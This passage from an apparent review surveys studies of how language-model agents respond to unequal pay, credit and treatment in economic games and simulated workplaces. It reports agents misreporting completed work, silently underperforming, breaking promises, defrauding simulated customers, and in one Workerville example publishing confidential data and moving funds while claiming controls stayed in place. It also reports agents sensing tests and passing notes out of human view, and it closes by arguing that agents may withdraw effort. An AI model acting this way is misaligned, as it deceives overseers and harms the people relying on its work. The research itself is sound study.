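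All these methods judge fairness by what agents receive. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue for judging it by whether agents have an equal say in the group's decisions. In their experiments, policies that aimed for fair outcomes sacrificed equal say, but guaranteeing equal say reduced equality of outcomes and total reward only a little. Under this approach, A would have a say in how the firm divides the credit before A starts on the invoices.

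## Language models in economic games

Researchers infer a language model's α and β, the weights on envy and guilt, from its choices in games. An envious model would be expected to turn down low offers or pay to reduce the earnings of someone who is ahead, and a guilty one to give away part of its own advantage. In models from 2024 and early 2025, guilt is easier to find than envy. Many of them offered generous shares and accepted small ones, but they could respond harshly when one player treated another unfairly. Newer models differ too much from one another to be summarized this way.

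### Punishing on someone else's behalf

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 1,017 adults in a third-party punishment game. The models were GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version), o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025). Each model played as 1,017 separate agents, and each agent made 60 decisions. In every round, one player divides 30 points with another and keeps between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points can then spend between 0 and 9 of them to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gains nothing from the punishment.

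All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rose sharply between a 15/15 and a 16/14 split and then stayed high, and price affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

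Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't predict this. The observer has only 10 points, so it is behind both players even after an equal split, and its combined shortfall is 10 points however they divide the 30. If the observer must give up 6 or more points to punish a 16/14 split, no amount of envy makes punishing worthwhile, because it falls behind the second player by at least as much as it catches up with the first. The models still leaned towards punishing in these cases. They seem to have applied a rule against unequal splits between other players, and the formula has no such rule.

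The procedure also made the punishment more severe. Before deciding, each agent had to rate how pleasant and how intense its emotions were. When Liu and colleagues removed these ratings, the models punished less, and for three of the four models the difference was larger than for people. The ratings are not evidence that a model feels anything, but a model that has just written down a strongly negative rating may then choose an action consistent with it.

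### A model that accepts almost anything

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports a very different pattern in Gemma-7B, a small Google model from early 2024. The model played the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 points, 100 times in each setting. It accepted any positive offer as responder and offered nearly half as proposer, averaging between 46 and 48 percent in the versions that gave the players a gender. The researchers estimated an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 from these choices. These estimates would make Gemma's guilt (β) stronger than its envy (α), the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people.

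Gemma's estimated α of 0.454 doesn't fit its behaviour. By the rejection threshold for the ultimatum game, a responder with that α should reject any offer below about 24 percent of the pot, and one that accepts 1 point out of 10 can have an α of at most 0.125. Corazzini and colleagues do not reconcile the two. They treat 0.454 as low because they compare it with human values of 0.6 to 1, but the average human estimate in Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis was 0.467. At face value, Gemma's α would therefore indicate about the same level of envy as an average person's.

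Offers had to be whole numbers, which is probably part of the problem. The lowest positive offer was 10 percent of the largest pot but 50 percent of the smallest. Accepting 1 point out of 4 is compatible with any α up to 0.5, and accepting 1 out of 3 with any α up to 1. An average over all the pots could therefore be moderate even for a model that never rejects an offer. Gemma's acceptance of the smallest offers is better evidence than the estimate, and it suggests little or no envy.

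The estimate of β has a different weakness. A proposer may offer half out of guilt or because it expects the other player to reject a smaller offer. If the estimate is right, though, β is above 0.5, the threshold at which B would share its payoff equally with A, so A would have no inequality to resent.

### What could explain the difference

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had the same models play several games, with 100 trials of each. They used four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, each made up of one model that answers directly and one that first reasons at length. In one of the games, the dictator game, the other player can't reject the split, so fear of rejection plays no part. GPT-4o gave away 50 percent on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash 47 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41 percent, while people typically give 20 to 30 percent.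 This supports the idea that such models dislike being ahead, or at least act as if they did.

The punishment games separate cases in which the model itself is the victim from cases in which it is a bystander:

| Model | Punished when it was the victim | Punished as a bystander | Smallest share accepted in the ultimatum game, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 10 percent |
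| o1 (reasoning) | 4 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 7 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 9 percent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 8 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 10 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 22 percent |

How often the two OpenAI models punished depended heavily on who the victim was. GPT-4o almost always punished on someone else's behalf and rarely on its own, which would reconcile Liu and colleagues' finding that observers punish severely with the finding that Gemma accepts whatever it is given. The Gemini and DeepSeek models don't fit this explanation, because they punished nearly as readily when they were the victims, yet they too accepted small shares in the ultimatum game. They may have reacted more to the other player's failure to cooperate than to the size of their own share,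 as reciprocity would predict.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the shares in the last column correspond to an α between about 0.08 and 0.39. All six models would therefore be below 0.4, the α at which A stops working at a 30/70 split, though DeepSeek-R1 would be only just below it. These are averages, and some models' answers varied a lot between trials.

Reasoning made the models less generous in all four families. GPT-4o contributed to a public good in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 99 to 93 with reasoning. The effect on punishment was mixed. Liu and colleagues also found that their two reasoning models were more sensitive to the price of punishing than the other two. If reasoning makes a model favour its own payoff, withdrawal should be less likely in the invoice job, where stopping costs A money, and more likely wherever free-riding pays.

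Low contribution can also spread within a group. Li and Shirado put two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents in one group for ten rounds. At first, GPT-4o contributed about 95 percent of the time and o1 about 20 percent. o1 then contributed somewhat more, but GPT-4o cut back so far that the group's overall contribution rate ended below 50 percent. GPT-4o's decline resembles that of human conditional cooperators.

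Some of the disagreement between studies may be due only to the choice of model and prompt. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 small open-weight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, through five kinds of game, with 9,115 runs. Gemma 2, the successor to the model that accepted everything, rejected essentially every offer in the standard ultimatum game, while Qwen3-8B accepted every offer. In a prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking another model to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

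### Models released in 2026

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in almost 52,000 trials. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. In the games that measure cooperation, Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, a small model from 2025. In the ultimatum game, Claude models offered 40 to 50 percent of the total, close to the human average.

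These models withdraw cooperation when a partner defects. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 percent after its partner had defected. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 62.8 and 0.4 percent. But as with the fines on human free-riders, either reciprocity or envy could explain this, and a model that only responds to defection would have no reason to withdraw cooperation from B. Affonso's set of games includes gift exchange, but the worker has no better-paid colleague to compare itself with.

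Cooperation rates differ widely between model generations. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. A firm that had tested one model's behavior would therefore have to test again after an upgrade. The estimates for the largest models are rough, because each played only one trial of each game against each of several fixed strategies.

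*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tests how models behave when they can get ahead. Two players take turns to pass or to end the game by taking 75 percent of a resource and leaving 25 percent. If nobody takes, both get half in one version and nothing in the other. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most steps. GPT-5.4 always took from the third step on. The older GPT-5.1 always passed in the version that ends in an equal split. Taking early is only weak evidence against guilt, since a player that passes risks the other taking next, but it is far less generous than GPT-4o's behaviour.

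### Telling a model to be fair

GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, was very patient in that game but cheated its customers in another. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used the model to simulate markets for expert services, such as repairs. In each market, four experts set prices and four customers choose among the experts. A customer is equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and only the expert knows which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer.

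With no rules to restrain them, GPT-5.1 experts always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, whether they had no stated goal or were told to maximise their own payoff. Erlei and Meub made other experts inequity-averse with the instruction "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B". This nearly eliminated fraud in the one-shot markets (600 across 12 conditions), but customers still stayed away because the fair experts' prices were too high.

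When the same eight agents met for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition, prices and participation were better. Inequity-averse experts rarely left a large problem unsolved, but they often sold the expensive treatment to customers with small problems. Erlei and Meub attribute this to an effort to narrow the payoff gap. If an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, treating a small problem honestly leaves the expert with 1 point and the customer with 7. Selling the expensive treatment instead reduces the customer's payoff to 3 and leaves the expert's unchanged. This narrows the gap from 6 points to 2 but lowers their combined payoff by 4.

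An envious A makes the same trade when it stops work. Total income over the 16 rounds was still higher with inequity-averse experts, at about 340 to 350, than with selfish experts or experts without a stated goal, at 150 to 320. Experts told to maximise the joint payoff produced about the same total income as the inequity-averse ones, but they charged so little that they lost money. The instruction to care only about fairness goes further than Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which always gives weight to one's own payoff.

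### Tone and explanations

A firm could also explain its split, or at least announce it politely. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether this affects how GPT-4, a model from 2023, responds to an offer. One agent proposed to keep five, six or seven of ten tokens, in a respectful or dismissive tone and with a clear or vague reason. The other agent accepted or rejected the offer. Each combination had a collaborative and a competitive version, making 24 conditions, and Binkyte ran each condition five times.

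The responder almost always rejected a 7/3 split, however politely the proposer put it. It accepted 6/4 mainly when the proposal was both respectful and well explained, and it sometimes rejected an equal split that came with an insult. Tone mattered more than explanation in the collaborative version and less in the competitive version.

GPT-4 was thus much less willing to accept offers than GPT-4o, which on average would accept 10 percent of a pot. The instructions are a likely reason, because Binkyte told the responder to assess tone and justification and to decide based on perceived fairness. The paper's example prompt also doesn't mention that the responder loses anything by rejecting an offer, so a rejection may have been closer to an objection than to giving up tokens. For the invoice job, the result suggests that an explanation could help with a small gap in credit, but it gives little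 reason to expect that an explanation would make a 70/30 split acceptable.

### Managers, peers and pay

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five agents each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 percent and is then divided equally among everyone. In most versions, one agent is a manager who sees what each agent contributed and can punish or reward that agent. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, all from 2024 or 2025. Each setup had five trials of 20 rounds.

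In one experiment, the elected manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, which the workers did not get. The agents responded by competing for the job. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals about elections, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds. With a salary, their rates rose to 23.8 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer deals too. GPT-4o never did. Neither envy nor guilt describes this response to unequal pay. It was possible only because the better-paid position was open to everyone, whereas A has no way to compete for B's share of the credit.

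The study's measure of cooperation would miss most withdrawal by the workers. Seyedin and colleagues count an agent as cooperative in any round where it contributes any tokens. In groups without a manager or messages, Claude scored 100 percent while contributing an average of only 10 of its 20 tokens. A worker that cut its contribution from 20 tokens to 1 in protest at the manager's salary would have kept the same score.

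The game does contain something like quiet underperformance. Workers see only the group's total, so an agent can promise a contribution and then give less. Qwen contributed nothing when left alone, but under a manager it contributed in 56 to 76 percent of rounds. The manager did not make Qwen more honest, and it still broke promises at rates of 13 to 33 percent. Grok contributed in 16 percent of rounds when left alone and in 100 percent under a manager, and it rarely lied.

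Punishment by peers worked less well than punishment by a manager. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, four copies of a model could spend points to fine one another after each of ten rounds. Bin Tareaf could compare games with and without fines for nine models. By the last round, four of the nine contributed significantly less when fines were possible, one of them by 53 percent of the endowment. Fines usually make people contribute more. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on fines, and did not change for the two models that never fined anyone. If A's complaint about B took the form of a fine, these results suggest that the pair would be unlikely to work better afterwards.

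### What the games leave out

A model that rejects 3 points loses only a number in a prompt, whereas a person who rejects 3 euros goes home with less money. This may be why the number of points it took to punish made so little difference to Liu and colleagues' agents. It also means that we can't read a model's α as the amount it would really sacrifice to close a gap.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested how models treat such numbers by multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not affect a selfish player or an inequity-averse one, since the gaps between payoffs scale by the same factor. In 10,000 games of ten rounds each, all five models changed how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with cooperation rates ranging from 37 to 45 percent,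 and Grok 4.20 changed most, with rates from 27 to 91 percent. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more after reading that they were selfish than after reading that they were cooperative. A designer who writes "be fair" into a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will act fairly.

The games are also famous, and models are trained on accounts of them. Bin Tareaf looked for signs of memorization by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100. A responder maximizing points should then reject any offer below 40. Of the 12 models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so reliably, and it was the only one with special training in reasoning. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its cut-off was near a third of the pot, the level below which people often reject offers, rather than at the 40 points implied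 by the new payoffs.

Newer models are even better at predicting human behaviour in these games. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests how well models predict choices in one game from choices in others. For responders in the ultimatum game, the average error was 14.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.6 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 29.9 for the small Qwen3-4B. A model that can predict when people reject an offer can also imitate their refusals without any aversion to unequal treatment, or avoid imitating them because it recognises the test. Tests with assigned work can use situations that look much less like a textbook experiment, such as a log that credits B with 70 percent of the invoices.

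## Language-model agents in simulated workplaces

In a simulated workplace, researchers give a model a job, a manager and colleagues, then record what it does or ask for its views afterwards. The simulation in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026) is the closest to A's situation, because some of its agents learned that pay was unequal for no good reason. This made little difference to their stated attitudes, and the study did not measure their effort.

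### Rejection, pay, manners and threats

Andrew Hall is a political economist at Stanford, and Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen study the economics of AI. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four that processed text. Its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. The researchers varied four conditions:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| The work | The manager accepts it quickly with specific feedback, or rejects adequate work five or six times without saying what is wrong |
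| Pay | Credits are equal, unequal because of performance, unequal because of a coin flip, or higher for a system that a human operates |
| The manager's manner | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The experiment covered all 32 combinations in 3,680 sessions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After the work, each agent rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI models. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

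Repeated rejection lowered the agents' stated faith in the system by 2 to 5 percent of the scale, at most about 0.3 points. The effect was largest for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". For Sonnet, the difference was 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered medium to large. Such a small shift can be large in standard deviations if a model's answers vary little. After repeated rejection, Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and unions, and agreed more that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini on these other topics did not change.

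Neither unequal pay nor a rude manager made a big difference. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this. If the sessions were spread evenly, each pay condition had 920, enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between two conditions. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork* that the result surprised Nguyen, who had expected agents to react to working hard for somebody else's benefit.

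Other press coverage doesn't mention pay. Futurism, for example, blames "increasingly cruel punishments" for the agents' complaints, although half of the agents got no warning of any consequences and the researchers identify the nature of the work as the main cause of the shift.

The result on pay is still weaker than it looks. The agents learned about their pay only once, after finishing the task, whereas the manager rejected their work repeatedly. A single notice may be too mild to change a model's answers. By contrast, the card sellers in Cohn and colleagues' field experiment knew about their unequal wages while they worked.

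It is also unclear which aspect of the rejections caused the shift. An agent whose manager kept rejecting its summary did more rounds of work, had a longer conversation to process and never found out what was wrong. An agent that got five rounds of clear, useful feedback might have answered quite differently, so the cause may not be the heavy workload that the word "overwork" in the title suggests.

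### Notes to later agents

A language-model agent normally keeps no memory of a session after it ends. Developers address this by having agents write notes, often called skills files, that agents read in later sessions. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked agents to write a short note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job, in which the manager accepts the work quickly.

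On average, agents that the manager had treated well showed a similar shift in attitudes after reading notes from repeatedly rejected agents. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but almost all described the working conditions. In one, Gemini told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to raise complaints. If there were none, the successor should "simply execute the task as given". Following this advice in the invoice job, A would object if it could and otherwise carry on, since the note doesn't recommend working less.

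The researchers call the follow-up preliminary because it was small. They also asked each agent for the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites remarks about the manager. If a firm asks its agents only for tips on reading invoices, they might never mention how anyone treated them.

Notes could still spoil an attempt to measure withdrawal. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the 70/30 split has made A careless, so it compares A with a fresh copy given an even split. If the copy reads A's old notes, it may start out with A's attitudes, and the comparison would then understate the effect of the split. The firm might not notice, because agents write these notes for other agents and people have little reason to read them. Filtering the notes could help, but it might also remove information that makes later sessions more competent.

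### From attitudes to effort

Hall, Imas and Nguyen suggest that agents may be more likely to shirk or even sabotage a task if they think the system is unfair, and they planned to test this. In March 2026, Hall told Lichtenberg that there is "no gap between what these agents say and what they do", but added that the team still had to check. In June, he told Gilson (2026, *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*) that they still wanted to connect the agents' attitudes to their behaviour, for example by finding out whether an agent that becomes more Marxist would write a different daily news summary.

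Hall's remark about words and deeds is too strong. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, some models promised to contribute tokens and then gave fewer than they had promised. An agent can presumably also do the reverse, writing a good summary and then an angry opinion piece about management.

Hall and his co-authors also could not have found shirking over pay by grading the existing summaries, because the agents finished their work before learning about the pay. To test for withdrawal, researchers would have to announce the split partway through a job, as happens to A, and then grade the rest of the work.

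*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kind of task that economists use to measure effort in people, and found that promising a model money for good performance had no detectable effect on its accuracy. A smaller reward may therefore not make a model work worse. But the promise concerned the model's own pay, and the card sellers also reacted to their partner's pay.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game that could be adapted to test withdrawal. One agent can pay a cost to obtain information that mainly helps the next agent on its team, and others can't easily observe whether it has done so. The paper separately measures whether the agent obtains the information, whether it passes it on, whether the next agent uses it, and how well the team does. Giving the next agent most of the credit could show whether the first agent stops looking for information,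 or keeps looking but stops sharing what it finds.

### Counterproductive work in Workerville

Organisational psychologists use the term counterproductive work behaviour for voluntary acts that harm an organisation or its members. A standard checklist divides these acts into theft, sabotage, production deviance, withdrawal and abuse of others. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the checklist to AI agents and tested six models with it.

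The paper leaves out withdrawal because on the checklist it concerns attendance and working hours, which the paper treats as applying only to people. But its measure of "production deviation" would cover much of A's behavior if A secretly skimmed invoices. The measure counts an agent that appears to comply while materially weakening the work, for example by falsely claiming to have finished, silently leaving out part of the task or delivering lower quality than it could. It does not count an agent that openly refuses unsafe work and completes the rest.

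Workerville consists of 210 office tasks in a sandbox, a closed test environment where actions have no outside effects. Each task has 16 versions, which vary in whether the supervisor, peers and long-term memory are positive, neutral or adverse. Luo and colleagues considered 81 of the tasks suitable for measuring production deviation. They ran each model once on every version of every task, and another model judged the records. On 200 test records, its verdicts on production deviation matched human experts' verdicts 95 percent of the time.

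None of the versions deliberately gives the agent less pay or credit than its peers, and Luo and colleagues leave incentives and organisational justice to future work. Their adverse supervisor, which they compare to an abusive human boss, mostly demands speed. It tells the agent to act before anyone has approved the action, or to hand over restricted documents. An agent that skips a check for this supervisor is following orders, not withholding effort in protest. Low status may also make agents more obedient. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests.

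The adverse memory comes closer to a grievance because it can contain resentment and hostile interpretations of the supervisor's behaviour. But it can also contain examples of acting first and doing poor work, so an agent that does poor work may only be copying what it has read.

All three adverse conditions had large effects. Production deviation rose from 23 to 56 percent when the memory was adverse instead of positive, from 26 to 61 percent with an adverse supervisor, and from 27 to 61 percent with adverse peers. All six models moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts:

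| Model | Production deviation when everything is neutral | Production deviation when everything is adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.8 percent | 88.5 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 percent | 69.2 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.0 percent | 67.9 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.0 percent | 67.9 percent |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 40.7 percent | 66.7 percent |
| HY-3 | 13.6 percent | 23.5 percent |

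Sonnet and HY-3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, had similar rates under neutral conditions. Under adverse conditions, Sonnet became the worst of the six models, while HY-3 remained the best. A model's behavior under neutral conditions is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under adverse ones.

In the version that Luo and colleagues call "Inner Resentment", the agent's memory contains repeated vilification of the supervisor, while its peers encourage it to follow the rules. Sonnet's production deviation rate was 88.7 percent, compared with 84.5 for GPT-5.2, 81.0 for Qwen and 23.5 for HY-3. With the same kind of memory but neutral peers, Sonnet's rate was only 39.7 percent and Qwen's was 59.3. Resentment alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the high rates, and the peers' encouragement seems to have raised them.

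A supportive supervisor did not reduce production deviation either. Across all six models, adding both a supportive supervisor and protective peers to an adverse memory raised production deviation from 55 to 71 percent. Resentment can't easily explain this, since a resentful employee would probably work better for a kinder boss. Even without any adverse condition, Sonnet's rate rose from 14.8 to 24.7 percent when the supervisor was supportive instead of neutral. The models might be reacting partly to having more messages to reconcile, regardless of their content.

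Luo and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that agents that behave like people do so for the same reasons. Psychologists explain people's counterproductive behaviour at work by a sense of injustice, envy and a wish to retaliate. According to Luo and colleagues, current agents have no such motives in the human sense, and their behaviour comes from the model processing instructions, messages and memories. The experiment can't settle what an agent experiences, but it shows that a theory of human grievance makes wrong predictions about these models.

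Production deviation is also an imperfect measure of effort. In one example, Qwen had to coordinate the release of evidence while keeping confidential notes private and preserving the approval trail. Its peers urged it to take a shortcut. At each of the five steps, it ran a workflow that published confidential material, transferred funds and emailed an outsider, while claiming to keep controls in place. The judge counted this as production deviation because Qwen never delivered the evidence as requested, even though it did a great deal of work, nearly all of it harmful.

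### Checking less without a grievance

An agent can also leave something unchecked when nobody has treated it badly. Suppose a supplier bills the firm twice for the same delivery, and one invoice goes to A and the other to B. Each invoice looks fine on its own, so A and B might both work carefully and still miss the duplicate because neither considers it their job to compare invoices. If the firm had just changed how it splits credit, it might wrongly blame that change for the error.

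Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the classic examples are bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by giving the same task to single agents and to teams. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked towards a shared goal, and they had no unequal pay to react to.

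In the main task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to at most 1,000 dollars per patient. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers measured which goal the agents favoured. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of a project manager and eight coders, with each coder building one part.

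The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, even though each team had nine agents. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

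Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams. The researchers then compared runs that behaved alike. The gap fell to 18.4 points when they accounted for testing, to 16.8 when they added noticing the harm, and to 3.9 when they added attempts to fix it. Together, the three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap. Teams' failure to act on known problems seems to have mattered more than their failure to look for problems, although each behaviour's share depends on the order in which the behaviours are added.

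This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not randomly assign which teams would test their program. The model that read the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgement, though it had to support each finding with a quotation. In a second task, teams building a news recommender also let through more misinformation, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The study tested only Claude models.

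The remedies that worked support the explanation. The most reliable was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Neither having agents review one another's code nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it either.

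For the invoice job, the even-split baseline should therefore come from the same pair rather than from A working alone, since A might check less just because it has a partner. The type of error can also help the firm distinguish the causes. Diffusion of responsibility would mostly lead the agents to miss errors that span both halves of the batch, like the duplicate bill, whereas an agent that withdraws effort would also miss errors within its own half. If the cause is diffusion, giving A more credit will not help, but asking one of the two to check the whole batch might.

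### Does it matter if the agent is playing a part?

Hall, Imas and Nguyen describe their agents as role-playing and do not claim that the agents resented anything. People often complain online about managers who keep rejecting good work without explanation, and a model given such a manager continues in the voice of an employee. This fits the theory of Marks and colleagues that a model learns to simulate many characters from human writing. Hall thinks Reddit posts are the likely source of the behaviour. Imas told Lichtenberg that nobody can trace it to a single source, because the training data covers so much of human writing.

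A reader's comment under Imas's copy of the post goes further and objects to the phrase "preference drift". The reader argues that class consciousness in people depends on bodies, material interests and economic dependence, none of which an agent has. On this view, the model is completing a familiar pattern, so no preference has drifted.

Role-play is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't test it, and it could explain almost any result. If unequal pay had changed the agents' attitudes and repeated rejection had not, role-play would have explained that just as well, because people also complain online about better-paid colleagues. To test this, researchers could describe the same pay gap once as a workplace complaint and once as a plain accounting entry. If the agents are role-playing, the wording should affect them more than the size of the gap does.

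An invoice error costs a firm the same whether A resents the split or is imitating someone who would. Hall, Imas and Nguyen make a similar argument about agents that decide insurance claims or shortlist job applicants. A persona that affects such decisions has real consequences even if the agent has no underlying attitude.

The reason A withdraws effort matters for predicting and preventing the behaviour. If A were protecting its own interests, it should react more strongly to larger gaps, and a larger share should restore its effort. But if A is playing a role, its reaction should depend on how closely its situation resembles a familiar story. A 45/55 split that another agent calls favouritism might then reduce A's effort more than a 30/70 split shown only as figures. The firm might fix the problem by rewriting the log without changing the split. It would also have to watch for the behaviour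 in agents that get equal credit but read many complaints.

Role-play also makes it harder to generalise from experiments. Hall, Imas and Nguyen saw clear signs in the agents' writing that some had realised they were in a study. An agent that has just had its work rejected six times and then gets a questionnaire about unions may give answers that seem to fit the story. A real invoice job has no questionnaire to prompt such answers. But an agent that suspects a test might also hide a tendency to slack off. The firm can avoid both problems by planting known errors among the invoices and counting how many A finds under each split.

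## Arguments for letting agents withdraw effort

The most developed argument for letting agents withdraw effort is that an agent that keeps working however others treat it is dependable, but other people's agents can take advantage of it. People also argue that a firm can learn from a drop in effort that it has allocated something badly, and that agents may have interests of their own.

### Protection against exploitation

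A and B have so far worked for one firm. Suppose instead that A works for a supplier and B for one of its customers, and that each sometimes needs a delivery record only the other can look up. A lookup costs the agent that does it 1 and is worth 3 to the other. The argument then runs:

1. A and B serve different principals, so nobody can order both of them to help.
2. If A helps whatever B does, B gains by taking A's help and giving none.
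3. If A stops helping when B does, B is better off helping, provided they are likely enough to meet again.
4. A's principal therefore does better if A is allowed to stop.

If both agents help, each gains 2 per round. Let w be the chance of another round. Helping throughout is worth 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, or 2 ÷ (1 − w). If B refuses, it gets 3 in that round and nothing afterwards if A then stops helping for good. Helping is at least as good for B when 2 ÷ (1 − w) is at least 3, so w must be at least one third. This is a low threshold, since at one third the agents meet only 1.5 times on average. Unlike in the one-shot reciprocity models, neither agent needs to want to repay kindness.

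A doesn't have to stop helping for good. Under tit-for-tat, an agent helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. If B refuses once, it gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so the threshold is again one third.

A single mistake, however, can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose A means to help but sends the wrong record. B treats this as a refusal and refuses in the next round, while A copies B's earlier help. They then take turns refusing until another slip either restores cooperation or leaves both refusing. If accidental help is as likely as accidental refusal, each agent ends up helping half the time, however rare the slips are. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two such players earn no more than two who choose at random, which here means 1 per round instead of 2.

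The remedy is to forgive some refusals. Suppose A still helps with probability f after B has refused. B saves 1 by refusing but loses 3 × (1 − f) on average in the next round, so it never benefits from refusing as long as f is at most two thirds. If both agents forgive close to two thirds of refusals and 1 percent of actions go wrong, each helps about 98 percent of the time. This assumes that they are almost certain to meet again. If the chance of another round is one half, they can forgive only a third of refusals.

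*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule to agents that remember several rounds. An agent that counts refusals over the last three rounds must lower its chance of helping by at least one ninth for each refusal. It could help eight ninths of the time after one refusal, seven ninths after two and six ninths after three, so A could protect itself without ever withdrawing its help completely.

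An agent can forgive fewer refusals when errors are frequent. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives a formula for games in which players take turns. By that formula, A could forgive 66 percent of refusals if 1 percent of actions went wrong, and 58 percent if 10 percent did. If a third or more of actions go wrong, no strategy of this kind can keep both sides cooperating.

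### What a partner did and what it earned

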